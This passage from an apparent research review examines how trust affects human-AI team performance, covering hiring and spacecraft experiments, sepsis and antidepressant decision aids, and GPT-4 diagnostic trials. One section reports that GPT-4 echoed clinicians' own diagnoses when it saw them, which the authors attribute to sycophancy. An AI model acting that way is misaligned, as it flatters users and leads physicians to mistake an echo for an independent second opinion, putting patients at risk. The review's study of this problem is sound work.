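Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had all the facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person, had only the facts that person would have had, and recommended one of the wrong candidates. Nobody told the teams how much information Alex had.

| Team | Chose Gamma | Followed Alex's recommendation | Trust in Alex (1–5) |
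|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | – | – |
| Three people and a fully informed Alex | 68% | 79% | 3.47 |
| Two people and a partly informed Alex | 29% | 41% | 3.21 |

The teams without Alex did about as well as guessing would, and the teams with a partly informed Alex did no better. Zercher and colleagues suggest that lower trust was central to this failure, because the teams with the partly informed Alex questioned it more and did not use its information well.

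A simpler explanation for the difference in accuracy is that the experiment varied whether Alex had the answer, which would have affected accuracy even if trust had been identical. Participants also rated their trust after the decision, so a less useful Alex may have received a lower rating. Trust differed by only 0.26 points, while accuracy differed by 39 percentage points.

The partly informed Alex's recommendation was wrong, so trusting it more would have hurt team performance. These teams needed to believe Alex's facts but reject its recommendation, and a single trust score cannot show whether they did both. A physician may likewise accept an AI's risk figures for a lung biopsy but not its recommendation.

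An AI can also influence a team that does not trust it. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* describes an experiment in which teams adopted an AI's wording even when they thought it was unhelpful. Low trust may therefore not prevent an AI from shaping how a team discusses a decision.

### An expert called Alice

Even an excellent AI teammate could make a team worse if people work badly with it because they think it is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) tested teams of three who steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. One member controlled left and right movement, another controlled up and down, and the third controlled speed. In ten teams, all three were ordinary participants. In the other twelve, the third member was "Alice", an experimenter, expert at the task, who was presented as an advanced AI.

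The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings. Her human teammates pressed their controls more often and spoke less than members of all-human teams. They may have been trying to make up for a partner they did not trust, which fits the idea that distrust leads people to waste effort.

But trust in Alice rose significantly over three sessions, and the teams with her did not catch up. The gap was significant only in the second and third sessions. If low trust had been the main cause, the gap should have shrunk. Less conversation cannot fully explain this either, because the gap also appeared in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

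The "AI" label also may not have caused the gap. Qin, Lee and Sajda ran the all-human teams and the teams with Alice in separate phases and do not report assigning people to them at random. Alice used a keyboard and monitor, while the participants wore virtual reality headsets. She was also told to behave consistently, which may have made her slower to adapt to each team. A better comparison would use the same expert and equipment throughout but tell only half the teams that she was an AI.

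### Outvoted by two AIs

In a study by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), each participant designed bridges with two AI teammates, and all three had an equal vote on the next change to the design. The researchers varied how good the AIs were and whether the AIs outvoted the human. According to Briefly's *When AI Overrules You*, which summarises a Psychology Today article on the study, 175 engineering students each completed 30 trials.

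Even one AI that was often wrong made the team perform significantly worse, and Briefly reports that it also reduced the students' trust. A survey of these teams would therefore have shown that teams with less trust built worse bridges, even if trust had no effect on the bridges. A poor AI could also have lowered both trust and performance in the drone crews, producing the same correlation.

The voting rule makes this especially plausible. If both AIs voted for a bad change, it went ahead no matter how little the student trusted them. Trust could matter only when the student's vote decided the outcome or when trust changed what the student proposed.

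However, people do not always trust an AI less when it performs badly. Students outvoted by poor AIs became more confident in themselves, according to Briefly. But Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports that in related research on design and decision-making, people often blamed themselves for an AI's poor performance and kept relying on it. People who wrongly blame themselves may keep trusting an AI that is making their team worse.

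None of these experiments shows that trust by itself makes a human-AI team perform better. The benchmark from human teams makes some effect plausible, particularly when people can choose whether to use an AI's advice. But a team's results seem to depend more on whether the AI performs well and whether team members share information, both of which can also affect trust.

### Teams without a score

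All these experiments needed a score, and the choice of score can remove the subjective part of a decision. People in Castelo and colleagues' research considered hiring very subjective. Zercher and colleagues gave it a correct answer by counting every strength and weakness equally. Yet the teams most often asked Alex how much particular qualities mattered in a pilot. A team that valued concentration over modesty might have had a good reason to choose someone other than Gamma, but the researchers would have marked it wrong.

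*When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) used a more subjective task. Each of the 126 participants worked with a partner, either an AI or a person playing a role, to plan and write astronomy articles for a general audience. Three experts rated the work for completeness, creativity and practical relevance, and agreed only moderately. The correlation between trust and performance was 0.59, about twice the benchmark for human teams.

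That does not mean trust matters twice as much in creative work. Participants rated their trust after finishing, so being pleased with their article may have led them to trust their partner more. It is also unclear who rated the performance used in the correlation. The experts marked out of 10, but the reported average of 3.57, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, looks more like a score from a five-point questionnaire. If participants rated their own performance, part of the correlation may exist because satisfied people gave high ratings to everything.

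When a decision has no reference answer, researchers also have to choose what counts as success, as with the diabetes drugs. Greater trust in an AI that favours early lung biopsies could lead doctors to catch more cancers early but also to perform more unnecessary procedures. In the same study, trust could then improve performance on one measure and worsen it on the other.

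## Sepsis and depression: how clinicians weigh AI treatment advice

A physician who doubts an AI's treatment advice can ignore it, halve the dose, or wait two hours and look again, whereas the drone crews could not fly without their pilot. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to AI advice on how to treat sepsis and which antidepressant to prescribe, two decisions on which experts disagree.

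### Why both treatments call for judgment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave clinicians a lot of discretion over how much fluid to give and when to start a vasopressor, as Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. One clinician described their own unit to the researchers as an "evidence-free zone". In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians received identical information about simulated patients but chose widely varying doses.

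Most of this disagreement is about which dose works best, since everyone wants the patient to survive.

Patients' preferences matter more in treating depression than in treating sepsis. US guidelines suggest four classes of drug to try first, and their average response rates are similar, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*. Individual patients respond very differently, and a drug may take 4 to 12 weeks to show an effect. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, reports a response rate of about 42% to 53% and describes the usual way of choosing a drug as trial and error. Prescribers therefore also consider side effects, other illnesses and which drugs have already failed. A sedating drug may suit a patient who cannot sleep but not one who drives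 for a living.

### Twenty-four clinicians and a sepsis model

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt a well-known model called the AI Clinician, using the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis. For each four-hour step of a hospital stay, the model uses measurements such as blood pressure and blood test results to place the patient in one of 750 states. It then uses past patients' outcomes to estimate how likely each of 25 treatments is to lead to survival, taking later treatments into account, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The treatments combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Researchers had tested the model only on past records, so nobody knew whether following it would save lives.

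The 24 clinicians, who all worked in intensive care in one US hospital system, thought aloud while treating four cases based on real patients. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done. Participants handled the first case without AI and the second with a written recommendation. The third case added a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the model had classified the patient. The fourth replaced that chart with one comparing five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often clinicians had used it.

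The researchers found four patterns in the transcripts.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Weighed each part, and could follow, change or postpone it |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of every recommendation |

The last label describes behaviour, so "reliance" would be a better word. The paper uses "Rely" for this pattern elsewhere. Seniority did not seem to explain how clinicians responded to the AI. Both clinicians in the "Trust" group were senior physicians, as were most of those who ignored its advice.

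The twelve negotiators disregarded the AI's advice in 18 of the 36 decisions for which they saw it, adopted all of it in 6, and used some of it in the other 12.

### Following half a recommendation

One clinician, advised to start a vasopressor, did not object to the drug but wanted to give fluids first. The vasopressor could follow within a couple of hours if the patient had not responded. This response is hard to classify as either accepting or rejecting the advice.

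Suppose a clinician plans to give more fluid and no vasopressor, and an AI recommends the reverse. The table shows four things the clinician might do and how each would count on two simple scores.

| Final decision | Matches both parts | Matches at least one part | Advice changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid only, as planned | No | No | No |
| Fluid now, vasopressor in two hours if needed | No | No | Yes |
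| Vasopressor now, plus a little fluid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vasopressor only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only full matches count, the first three decisions get the same score, although the advice changed the second and third. Counting partial matches captures the change in the third decision but not the second. Both scores would also attribute a decision to the AI when the clinician had already planned to give only the vasopressor.

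Counting only the decisions that fully matched the AI's advice may understate its influence. Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians fully matched the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. Clinicians who saw the advice also became less likely to choose what most senior physicians had chosen without AI, with agreement falling from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the senior physicians' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI. The advice may therefore have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without moving them all the way to the AI's. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence of such an effect.

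When the advice is a dose, researchers can measure how far the physician's dose moves towards it, as in the experiments on algorithm appreciation. Suppose a physician plans 200 ml of fluid an hour and no vasopressor. The AI suggests 100 ml and a vasopressor dose of 0.10, and the physician settles on 150 ml and 0.02. The fluid advice has a weight of (150 − 200) / (100 − 200) = 0.5, and the vasopressor advice has a weight of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. Averaging them to 0.35 would hide that the physician found the fluid advice much more convincing than the vasopressor advice, and even two separate weights do not measure timing.

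Clinicians differed in which treatment decisions they would leave to the AI. One agreed with its general plan and was glad to let it set the amount of fluid, because it meant "one less decision". Another objected that 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Negotiators were more open to unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable and a mistake would do less harm.

Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that clinicians also tended to have a general level of trust or scepticism towards the system as a whole, which hardly changed with the type of patient. One participant, puzzled by a suggestion to start vasopressors in a patient whose blood pressure was not low, was "rapidly losing faith" in the AI. Perhaps general trust determines whether a clinician considers the advice at all, and the details then determine how much of it they use.

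### Help before the final decision

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient again before deciding, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. An AI could help with this stage instead of recommending a treatment. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explores this idea for diagnosing sepsis rather than treating it.

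In interviews, five physicians and a nurse all welcomed the idea of more AI support, but they ignored the sepsis warning score their hospital used. The score, built into the widely used patient record system Epic, often arrived after they had started treatment, and one physician said that relying on it would put the emergency department three to four hours behind. A better model might fix the delay, but the clinicians also objected that the score gave them a conclusion, which was their job to reach, and no guidance on what to do next. They would have preferred an AI that raised sepsis as a possibility or suggested which blood tests to order.

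Zhang and colleagues then built a prototype called SepsisLab. It predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and ranks the missing tests by how much their results would reduce that uncertainty. On past records, it scored 0.79 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without when it had no test results (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With about a tenth of the results, chosen by the system, it scored 0.89, close to the 0.90 it scored with all of them.

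All six clinicians liked the suggested tests, and one said he would simply order them. But their own complaints had shaped the design, and each spent about half an hour with it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

It makes sense that people find an AI's suggested tests easier to trust than its suggested treatments. A test soon produces a result that the clinician can interpret herself, while following a suggested treatment means accepting the AI's conclusion. However, a clinician who orders every test the AI suggests is relying on it heavily, even if it doesn't feel that way. Tests also add costs, as in Xi's comparison of language models with physicians.

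### Does adapting the advice improve it?

In later studies of sepsis treatment, clinicians also reworked the advice they received. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, physicians changed a dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, though they would have stopped most of its unsafe suggestions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 physicians training in intensive care thought aloud about four difficult cases. One patient had been accumulating fluid, and every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw such a display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw no AI, so merely mentioning an option can influence a decision. Other physicians adjusted the AI's proposals, for example by holding back a second vasopressor until they had seen how the patient responded to fluids.

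Neither of these studies, nor the one from 2023, could show whether adapting advice improves treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their model finds the 100 most similar past patients and favours the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers chose six complex cases, a type the model handles less well, and 228 US critical care physicians each made decisions on four to six of them. Five experts had rated every possible plan for each patient, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

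| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, but not significantly better than physicians without AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that physicians can cope with mediocre advice than that such advice helps.

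Seeing the AI's recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But the quality of the advice did matter for how often they chose a neighbouring plan, one that kept the AI's advice on either fluid or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. The share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

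The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs to be replicated. Adapting a recommendation also works only if a better treatment is close to the one recommended. If the AI had been wrong about both fluids and vasopressors, a small adjustment would not have fixed the plan.

The researchers expected the less direct formats to protect physicians' own judgment, but the opposite seems to have happened. Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated that the options conflicted, but five who saw a single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient. This may be because a clear proposal is easier to argue with.

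"Optimal" here means that an expert panel preferred the plan, and the panel needed to discuss 28 of its 88 ratings. In every case, the experts thought at least three treatments would probably help, so some decisions not rated optimal were still reasonable. However, the results were very similar when Sivaraman and colleagues used a looser standard.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues studied 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios came without AI advice, eight with a correct AI recommendation and four with an incorrect one.

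Five experts in psychiatric drugs scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and the researchers used the most common score. A correct recommendation was the top-scoring drug, and an incorrect one was the lowest-scoring, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so they could control when the "AI" was wrong. Each recommendation headed a list of five drugs, and the other four were always reasonable.

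The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- rules of thumb from experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

| Advice | Accuracy (0–1) | Confidence in the decision (1–5) |
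|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Correct | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 | 3.62 |
| Incorrect, explained by patient features | 0.262 | 3.67 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve accuracy, while incorrect advice lowered it. Correct recommendations moved the average score only about 4% of the way to 1, the score clinicians would have received by always following them. Incorrect recommendations moved it about 16% of the way to 0. Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with the AI, almost the same as without it and far below the 0.667 they would have scored by always following its advice.

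Clinicians' confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions. Those who had just taken bad advice felt about as sure as those who had taken none, so a hospital could not find bad decisions by asking clinicians how confident they were.

Attitudes also predicted reliance poorly. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful than others did, yet chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it.

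The clinicians' low scores without AI partly reflect how often practising psychiatrists disagreed with five academic experts from the northeastern United States, so the results do not necessarily mean that clinicians wasted good advice. The descriptions gave the patient's symptoms, other conditions and a drug that had failed, but not what the patient wanted from treatment. "Accuracy" is therefore agreement with a panel about a patient whose preferences nobody knew. The missing preferences matter less for the incorrect recommendations, because a drug that is risky for someone with heart disease is a poor choice whatever the patient prefers.

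*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a decision aid covering 14 antidepressants on simulated patients. *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (2025) proposes a new kind of explanation. Neither of these more recent papers confirms or contradicts what Jacobs and colleagues found about prescribers.

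### What explanations improved

So far, explanations have improved clinicians' opinions of the AI more than their decisions, even though better explanations should help clinicians decide which parts of its advice to follow if they judge advice by the reasons for it.

In the 2023 sepsis study, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a 7-point scale when they saw which measurements had influenced it than when they saw only a written recommendation. They also said it increased their confidence more. Their agreement with the AI did not change, and they found the cases harder with the treatment comparison than with no AI. Clinicians always saw the charts after the plain recommendation, so growing used to the system may explain some of the improvement in ratings.

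In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors cases with and without explanations of the AI's advice. The AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

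There is also no good evidence that explanations help clinicians notice bad advice. Among the antidepressant prescribers, accuracy was lowest when incorrect advice was explained with patient features, but the results for the four kinds of explanation overlapped too much to show that this kind was worse than none. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 physicians on the simulated ward looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. They did not look clearly longer at the explanations beside the unsafe recommendations, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

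One reason may be that many of these explanations did not show physicians why the recommended treatment was better than the one they had in mind. A list of influential measurements shows only why the model classes a patient as similar to certain others. One clinician rejected a sepsis recommendation because he could not see why a low result on a kidney test would favour fluids over vasopressors. Another gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after the comparison of treatments showed that few clinicians had done so in similar cases. The explanation proposed for antidepressants in 2025 also compares treatments, by showing whether a patient would have improved on a different drug. This seems more promising, but prescribers would need to show that they choose better with it, not just that they like it.

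As with the diabetes drugs, any such comparison depends on what counts as success. The sepsis models recommend whatever lowers the risk of death. One physician in the 2026 think-aloud study called that the appropriate outcome, while another was thinking mainly about how to get the patient off vasopressors. The 14-drug antidepressant aid counts a drug as successful if the patient took it for at least 10 weeks without switching or adding another. A patient could meet that standard while sleeping badly and gaining weight. A psychiatrist who knows this can use the AI to predict which drugs a patient is likely to keep taking, then ask the patient which of those they would want to take.

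## GPT-4 as a partner in diagnosis and patient management

The AI systems for sepsis and depression recommended treatments from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot can also discuss what to do when no guideline applies. Overlapping teams at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other US hospitals ran three linked trials to test whether physicians reason better with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The first trial covered diagnosis, and the second covered management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient. The third returned to diagnosis with a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a collaborator.

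### A chatbot that scored higher alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half had only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the other half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The cases remain unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

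For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the chatbot marked the answers out of 19. Fifteen points were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence, two for the final diagnosis, and two for the next steps. A physician who reached the right diagnosis but explained it badly could therefore get a poor score.

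The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

A physician who had copied GPT-4's answers would have done much better than most participants. In UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?*, co-author Andrew Parsons said he was surprised that adding a physician had lowered accuracy.

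The physicians may have trusted the chatbot too little, although all 22 whose transcripts survived had consulted it. Differences in prompting are another possible explanation. The researchers got the 92% by pasting in each whole case with a prompt they had refined in advance, while the physicians had no training and could ask whatever they liked. A physician who asked only what causes a lacy purple rash did not give GPT-4 the whole case to solve. Some physicians may also have read a correct suggestion and dismissed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

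### Scoring a decision with no single right answer

Management decisions are harder to grade than diagnoses because the best choice can depend on the patient and the health system. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of a lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, and a scheduled one if the health system can be relied on to arrange it. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead, and one with a short life expectancy might just have repeat scans.

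The researchers adapted five cases from a medical podcast series about decisions without clear right answers. For each case, a panel of one researcher, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field drew up a marking scheme. The panel used a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise a draft over several rounds until they broadly agree. The scheme gave points for every answer the panel thought reasonable, up to a maximum for each question, and took none away for wrong answers.

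One case concerned a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. Answers could earn up to 23 points for the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for monitoring after discharge. Goh and colleagues print one answer that earned 21 points and another that earned 8.

This method allows for disagreement better than a single correct answer would, because two physicians with different reasonable plans can both earn points. But it mainly measures how much of the panel's list a physician covers, so a physician who mentions six sensible options can outscore one who names only the best option. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against reading 40% as a pass or a fail.

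The graders applied the schemes consistently, with an agreement statistic of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between graders does not show that a higher score means better care, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the schemes outside their study.

### What GPT-4 added to management decisions

In this trial, 92 physicians saw each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with only their usual resources. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as physicians who used it.

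Longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of having GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. The extra length may have been padding that happened to match the marking scheme, or GPT-4 may have reminded physicians of things worth writing down.

Physicians with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time reduced their advantage, but only to 5.4 points. Goh and colleagues suggest adding a group that has to pause and reconsider without AI, which would show how much of the benefit comes from slowing down.

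Because wrong answers lost no points, one researcher rated every response for possible harm without knowing who had written it. The share of responses that could have caused severe harm was 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. GPT-4 therefore seems to have helped physicians think of more good ideas, but not to have made them noticeably less likely to propose a dangerous one.

GPT-4 may have helped physicians with management but not diagnosis because adding a suggestion probably takes less trust than replacing one's own conclusion. The two trials used different cases and scores, so any explanation is partly a guess. The diagnostic form had room for only three possible diagnoses, so a physician who wanted to use GPT-4's suggestion might have had to give up one of their own. The management questions let physicians add a forgotten test or follow-up appointment to a plan they already had.

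### A version built to collaborate

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six diagnostic cases and the 19-point score in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They used a long prompt, rather than retraining, to make GPT-4 follow a set procedure, and they randomly assigned small groups of physicians to one of two versions. The analysis covers 70 physicians, 27 who saw the AI's opinion first and 43 who saw it second.

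1. The clinician and the AI each assess the case. In the AI-second version, clinicians wrote their answers with conventional resources, then pasted the case and those answers into the chat. In the AI-first version, they pasted in only the case and read the AI's assessment before writing their own.
2. The AI offers five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The clinicians had to give only three of each, and the longer lists were there to broaden their thinking.
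3. The AI combines the two assessments in a table. It shows who proposed each diagnosis, where the two agree and disagree, and what speaks for and against each diagnosis. Clinicians in the AI-second group saw this table straight away, while those in the AI-first group could ask for it.
4. The clinician can question the AI or argue with it, then submits final answers. Those in the AI-second group either revised their first answers or kept them.

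In one dialogue, a physician objected that the AI had reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the AI accepted the correction. This exchange is closer to McGrath and colleagues' idea of a teammate than to a chatbot that only answers questions, although the physician and the AI work together for only an hour.

The table compares the three trials. It gives medians for the 2024 trial and averages for the other two.

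| Trial | Usual resources | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, ordinary chatbot (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, collaborative version (2026) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

Both versions of the collaborative workflow clearly outperformed conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from GPT-4 alone, whose median score of 89.5% was close to the 92% it scored in 2024. Because GPT-4 had not improved, Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the collaborative design.

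That may be right, but the trial had no group that used the ordinary chatbot. Under the new procedure, every clinician also had to paste in the whole case, which could have solved much of the earlier problem without any table or dialogue. The participants also had more experience with generative AI, which 39% used at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial.

The dialogue does not seem to have been essential. Fourteen of the 43 clinicians in the AI-second group typed nothing beyond what the procedure required, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. In about 10% of that group's cases, the AI failed to produce the combined table.

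The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the AI-second group rather than from a separate control group, so those clinicians' improvement to 82% includes whatever they would have gained from a second look without AI. The AI-first group had no earlier answers to revise and still scored 85%, so a second look is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

Everett and colleagues looked separately at the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which they call clinically actionable because they affect what happens to the patient. After clinicians in the AI-second group consulted the AI, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), usually by one point. The average gain of 7 points doesn't show these declines, and a hospital would want to know what happened in the 12 cases before adopting such a system.

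### Who should go first

The 3-point gap between AI first and AI second could easily be due to chance, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the clinically actionable part (*p* = 0.026).

Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive before clinicians have reached their own view. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to what a person sees first. Similar evidence comes from HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an abstract posted on a health information forum. It reports on 52 clinical studies in which teams gained more when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

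Anchoring on an AI that scores 87% will tend to help a clinician who would otherwise score 75%. Anchoring does harm when the AI is wrong, which researchers have tested by planting errors in its advice. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, patients trusted physicians more when the physician had formed an opinion before looking at the AI's diagnosis, so the order that earns more trust may not produce the best answers.

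Letting the clinician go first caused another problem, because the AI anchored on the clinician's answers. The prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they were already in the chat. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that a clinician had written before consulting it. When the clinician's answers were in the chat, the list contained all three in 48% of cases. When they were not, the list was compared with the diagnoses of a clinician who had worked on the same case, and it contained all three in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

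The researchers did this analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The sample covers only two of the six cases, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. Still, the difference between 48% and 3% is large. One likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

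This matters because agreement is only informative if the second opinion is independent. In the earlier example, a physician and an AI that were each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, were right 94% of the time when they agreed. If the AI instead simply repeated the physician's diagnosis for 50 of every 100 patients, the two would agree on 84 patients and be right about 72 of them, or 86%. Only 8 of the physician's 20 mistakes would lead to a disagreement, down from 16. A physician who still treated the AI's agreement as independent would be overtrusting it, even though the AI was as accurate as before.

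Better instructions may not fix this, since the prompt already asked for independence. A safer design would have the software send the AI the case alone, save its assessment, and only then reveal the clinician's answers. Independence can be valuable. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* statistically combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately, and the combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either the physicians or the models. Diagnoses are easier to combine this way than management plans, because no formula can average a biopsy now with a scan in three months.

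### Liking the AI and trusting it

Before using the system, 91% of Everett and colleagues' participants said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, and afterwards 99% did. Nearly all enjoyed working with it, and at least 95% of each group said they would use it in their daily work. These answers measure acceptance more than trust. They also come from people who had volunteered for a study of AI and were mostly open to it already.

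About 96% also said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their lists of diagnoses. Higher confidence was reasonable on average, since scores went up. But the survey covered the whole session, so it doesn't show whether clinicians also felt more confident in the 12 cases where their decisions got worse.

None of the three trials shows how much trust contributed to performance. Goh and colleagues varied whether physicians had GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues varied when they saw its output, but neither team deliberately varied how much participants trusted the AI. Correlating attitudes with scores, as researchers did with the drone crews, would not have taught Everett and colleagues much, because almost all their participants held the same favourable attitude.

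A future trial could give all its physicians the same chatbot and tell only half of them, truthfully, that it scores 92% on its own on similar cases. If the informed half relied on it more and scored higher, trust would be a plausible cause. It is less clear what to tell physicians about management decisions, because even an accurate statement like "It covers 44% of an expert panel's list, and physicians cover 36%" gives them little idea of when to follow the chatbot's advice.

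### Better than physicians alone, but not better than the AI

In all three trials, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it but no higher than GPT-4 alone. This pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g*, like Cohen's *d*, expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

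People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiments. In one, people classifying pictures of birds got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI again got 73%, and the two together got only 69%.

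Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, calibrating trust depends partly on the user's own skill, and physicians will find it harder as AI overtakes them. The 2024 diagnosis trial looks similar to the hotel review case, in that the AI was much stronger than the physicians and they made little use of its advantage.

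Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and were more optimistic. They argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. The table shows how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone.

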